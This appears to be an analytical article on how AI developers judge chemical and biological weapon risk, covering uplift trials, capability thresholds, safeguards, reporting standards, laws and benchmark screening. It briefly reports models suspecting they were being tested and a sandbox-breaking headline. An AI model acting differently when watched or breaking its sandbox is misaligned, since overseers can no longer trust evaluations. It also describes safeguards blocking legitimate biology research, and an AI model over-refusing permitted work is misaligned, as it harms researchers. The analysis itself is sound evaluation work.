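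The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately estimated a lower outbreak risk than the rest, with a median of 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. But 15 people is a small group, and skill at predicting how students will do in a laboratory may have little to do with skill at predicting terrorism.

Anterola and colleagues point out that there has effectively been no successful sophisticated biological attack in modern times. Past attacks therefore can't show how likely an attacker is to complete every step, or how much harm would follow. Experts can estimate each term more carefully and state their uncertainty, but they can't check their estimates against a record of similar events.

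Waiting for new evidence would take too long. The probability of ten years without a large epidemic caused by people is about 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so such a decade would favour the lower estimate only slightly. It would take about 190 years without such an epidemic to favour it by ten to one, and the risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments and companies withhold key evidence about malicious actors and the technical difficulties they face, and that rules often prohibit testing. Some officials may therefore have better estimates of intent or capability than the published ones, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

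These forecasts concern biology and don't transfer to chemical weapons, which can't spread from person to person. There is a longer record of real chemical plots, including those Amazon used to set its requirement for success. That record can help estimate how often attackers have succeeded, but nearly all of it predates capable language models, so it can't show how much a model would change that rate.

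## Which evidence can settle a release decision in time

The developer of a newly trained model has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. According to the METR post about Active Site's trial, companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks to decide. Nobody could estimate the yearly risk of an attack in that time, and most of the companies' safety policies require them to determine only whether the model has reached a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

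### What the thresholds ask for

The table paraphrases three companies' chemical and biological thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quoted most of them in July 2026. The CB-2 wording is newer and comes from Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Written as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Uplift, with no stated baseline |
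| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Stand in for the scarce specialists it would need to develop a new kind of weapon | Capability, compared with human experts |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Give meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift, with a fixed baseline |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering or synthesis without people | Uplift in the first half, capability in the second |
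| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Give enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and expected harm |

None of these thresholds mentions a model's rank or test score. Four of the five are defined at least partly in terms of uplift, so in their written policies the companies agree with the people who want to measure it. But none of the thresholds specifies how much uplift is too much, so even a perfect trial showing that a model doubled novices' success rate from 6% to 12% might not settle whether the model had reached the threshold.

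In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic admitted that for CB-1 "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". CB-2 at the time covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" did that if the definition was taken literally. It thought the literal reading missed the risks the policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording.

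The revised CB-2 is harder to reach because a model now has to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, saying so would have come close to finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but when a company rewrites a threshold once its models seem to meet it, outsiders have less reason to treat the next one as a commitment.

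Anthropic's February 2026 policy had already put less emphasis on thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

Google DeepMind's threshold may be the hardest to test because it depends on expected harm, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate that for biology. The company still concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold.

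### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly got around these difficulties at the lower thresholds by adding safeguards whenever they couldn't rule out danger. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough uplift to require its AI Safety Level 3 protections, so it released the model with them (*System card*, 2025). Later that year, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High threshold but treated it as High anyway, and it did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

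By then Anthropic was relying on comparisons with its earlier models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it repeated that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. But Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than models Anthropic already treated as having CB-1 capabilities, so Anthropic gave it the same kind of protection. A ranking is enough for that step without measuring uplift. Anthropic adds that once the protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

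Whether this much caution is reasonable depends on what it costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the harm they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

With invented values of 100 for L and 1 for C, the cut-off is 1%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model doubles novices' success, and otherwise expects no effect. A result like Active Site's, which was about six times as likely if models made no difference as if they doubled success, would lower that 20% to about 4%. This is still above the cut-off, so the developer should keep the safeguards. A second independent trial with the same result would lower the probability to about 0.7%, and dropping the safeguards would then make sense.

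When the harm from a possible attack would far outweigh the burden of the safeguards, a single reassuring trial may not change the release decision. Benchmarks can settle the decision sooner than a trial, because a high score is enough to show that nobody can rule out the danger.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate researchers. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for vetted organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further fall of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic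 released in November.

Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the blocks it removed had hindered researchers without improving safety. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, and the weaker Claude Opus 5 answers those instead. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical research organisations to apply for access to Mythos.

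Safeguards also protect only where they are applied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. During those eleven months, the decision to treat the models as dangerous gave no protection against misuse through those chats.

### Ruling out the higher threshold

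Anthropic's approach to CB-2 is different because it has concluded that its models fall short of that threshold, which requires evidence of something the models can't do. For Mythos 5.1, much of that evidence came from experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rated the uplift from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. The chemistry result is weak support for any conclusion because it comes from three people who disagreed about whether the model was useful at all.

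Anthropic also ran a planning exercise with five teams, each with a biologist who had a doctorate and a specialist in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

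This result is some evidence against the conclusion that the model can't replace scarce experts. Anthropic responds that the specialists still caught technical problems the model missed, and that the model's new ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor. Seven of nine participants also said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. But every team had the model, so the participants were guessing how they would have done without it.

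The November card for Mythos 5.2 contains more evidence of this kind. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below CB-2, but reasonably asks what number would have put it above. If nobody fixes a limit in advance, the estimate could rise to 30 days in the next card without changing the conclusion.

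### Trials that outlast the models

An uplift trial would be better evidence than any of this for CB-1 and for OpenAI's High threshold, but it takes too long to settle a release decision. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was still running. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic published system cards for at least nine models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2.

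The METR post suggests that developers can't run a trial for every release, and proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, while developers keep using benchmarks for each new model. If every trial took two months and the results took another six to appear, as Active Site's did, a model released just after one trial began could wait six months for the next trial and eight more for its results. Even if researchers published within a month, the total wait could be nine months.

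Such trials would mainly show whether the benchmarks are good proxies, and would come too late to inform the release. The post therefore limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows a high risk, and a few months at a higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

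Money is not the main obstacle to running a trial. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. An evaluator can reuse a benchmark, but according to the post, models often beat the experts within months, after which the benchmark can no longer rule much out. Staff time is scarcer than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

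The post also says that adding another model to a trial is easy because most of the costs are fixed. That holds if participants can switch between models, as in Active Site's trial, but not if each model needs its own group.

The trial was more useful because people had recorded their forecasts before it began. Otherwise, people could easily have said afterwards that everyone had expected novices to struggle.

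Even so, the post treats trials as one source of evidence among several. Active Site tested whether novices can do laboratory work, and a study of expert teams working on something new would be much harder to recruit for and to score. The post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters probably take months to develop. That advice fits what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, and it makes the timing problem less serious because a late trial does little damage if the safeguards are already running. However, if the model turns out to be harmless, a late trial leaves researchers with unnecessary restrictions for longer.

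### What model reports leave out

Outsiders mostly have to judge these decisions from what the companies publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat a test is meant to address, how its makers built and scored it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the results and their uncertainty, the human or other baseline, and the company's interpretation. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

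The standard applies to how a company reports a test, so a bad test can score well if the company describes it fully. The criteria also leave out uplift trials, for which McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary guidance.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report has 23 criteria to meet, since some, such as those for human and automated grading, are alternatives. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of which results would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

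All three reports came out before the standard, and the people grading them had helped write the standard. But the graders had picked three of the most detailed reports available, so most other companies would probably have done worse.

Some of the omissions affect how models compare. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of the VCT in which the model picks one answer. But in the all-or-nothing format that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

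The Gemini report had the opposite gap. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but left out the experts' scores, so readers could rank Google's models but couldn't compare them with experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the rest.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card handles a similar problem better. Anthropic had updated its version of the VCT, and it published scores from both versions. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (59% to 56%) and lower on the new one (55% to 59%). Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and readers who see both sets of scores have good reason to agree.

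### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarise these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Benchmark scores and trial results don't measure harm of that kind.

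Anterola and colleagues also note that SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. The evidence a company needs therefore depends heavily on what it has promised. A company that promised an uplift trial before every release could be penalised for skipping one, but a breach would be much harder to show if it had promised only an overall judgement, as xAI now does.

The European Code of Practice is more specific in at least one way, since its reference-model provision lets a comparison between models replace some testing. Anthropic's single compliance framework for the Californian and European rules defines CB-1 and CB-2 as the company's own policy does, so the difficulty of judging CB-1 also affects its legal compliance. A shared minimum standard would avoid this, but Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body could enforce one across companies.

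### Screening twenty models

One compromise is to run benchmarks on every model and reserve uplift trials for those that score above a threshold. Developers already do something similar. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. This method is quick, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to every model the company clears by comparison with it.

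In the invented example below, four of the 20 models are dangerous. The screen flags three of those four, along with six harmless models.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a trial | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Cleared without a trial | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The screen avoids 11 trials. At Active Site's price, that saves $20.9 million of the $38 million total, and at two single-model trials a year, it cuts the testing time from ten years to four and a half. A cleared model still has a one in 11 chance of being dangerous, down from one in five before the screen, so passing is far from proof that a model is safe.

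The six false alarms cost money and delay releases. The missed model is a much bigger problem because attackers don't have to pick a model at random. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a dangerous task without a model, each dangerous model raises this to 12%, and safeguards bring it back down to 6%. The developers add safeguards to the three models that the screen caught. If people choose among the four at random, their average success rate falls from 12% to 7.5%. But people who know which model helps most will use the fourth and still succeed 12% of the time, as they would have if the screen had caught none.

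Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, since they may not know which model is best, but a developer can't count on that. If this screen has an independent 75% chance of catching each of the four dangerous models, it catches all four only about 32% of the time. For a 90% chance of catching all four, it would need to catch each one about 97% of the time.

The trials can also miss dangerous models. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so trials like it would identify only about one of the three dangerous models that reached them. Missing the others matters less if developers keep safeguards on every flagged model until they have strong evidence that it is harmless. The cleared model doesn't get that protection, because nobody is examining it any more.

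Testers are most likely to miss a dangerous model if it has ordinary scores but gives good advice at the steps where beginners fail. A model might also score low because it refused to answer, which is why Anthropic ran several of its tests on a version without safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict, though the suspicion doesn't show that they hid any ability.

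A developer could check the screen by running trials on a few randomly chosen models that it cleared. Two such trials would have only an 18% chance of including the missed model, but trials over several years would give some idea of how often the screen fails.

Lowering the screen's cutoff is more direct. If flagging 15 models instead of nine caught all four dangerous ones, the six extra trials would cost $11.4 million, and the screen would still avoid five trials. Anthropic counts a VCT score as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. But a cutoff of 22.1% would be too low, because it would send every leading model to trial and save nothing. The right cutoff depends partly on whether the developer can correct a mistake, as it can with a closed model but not with open weights.
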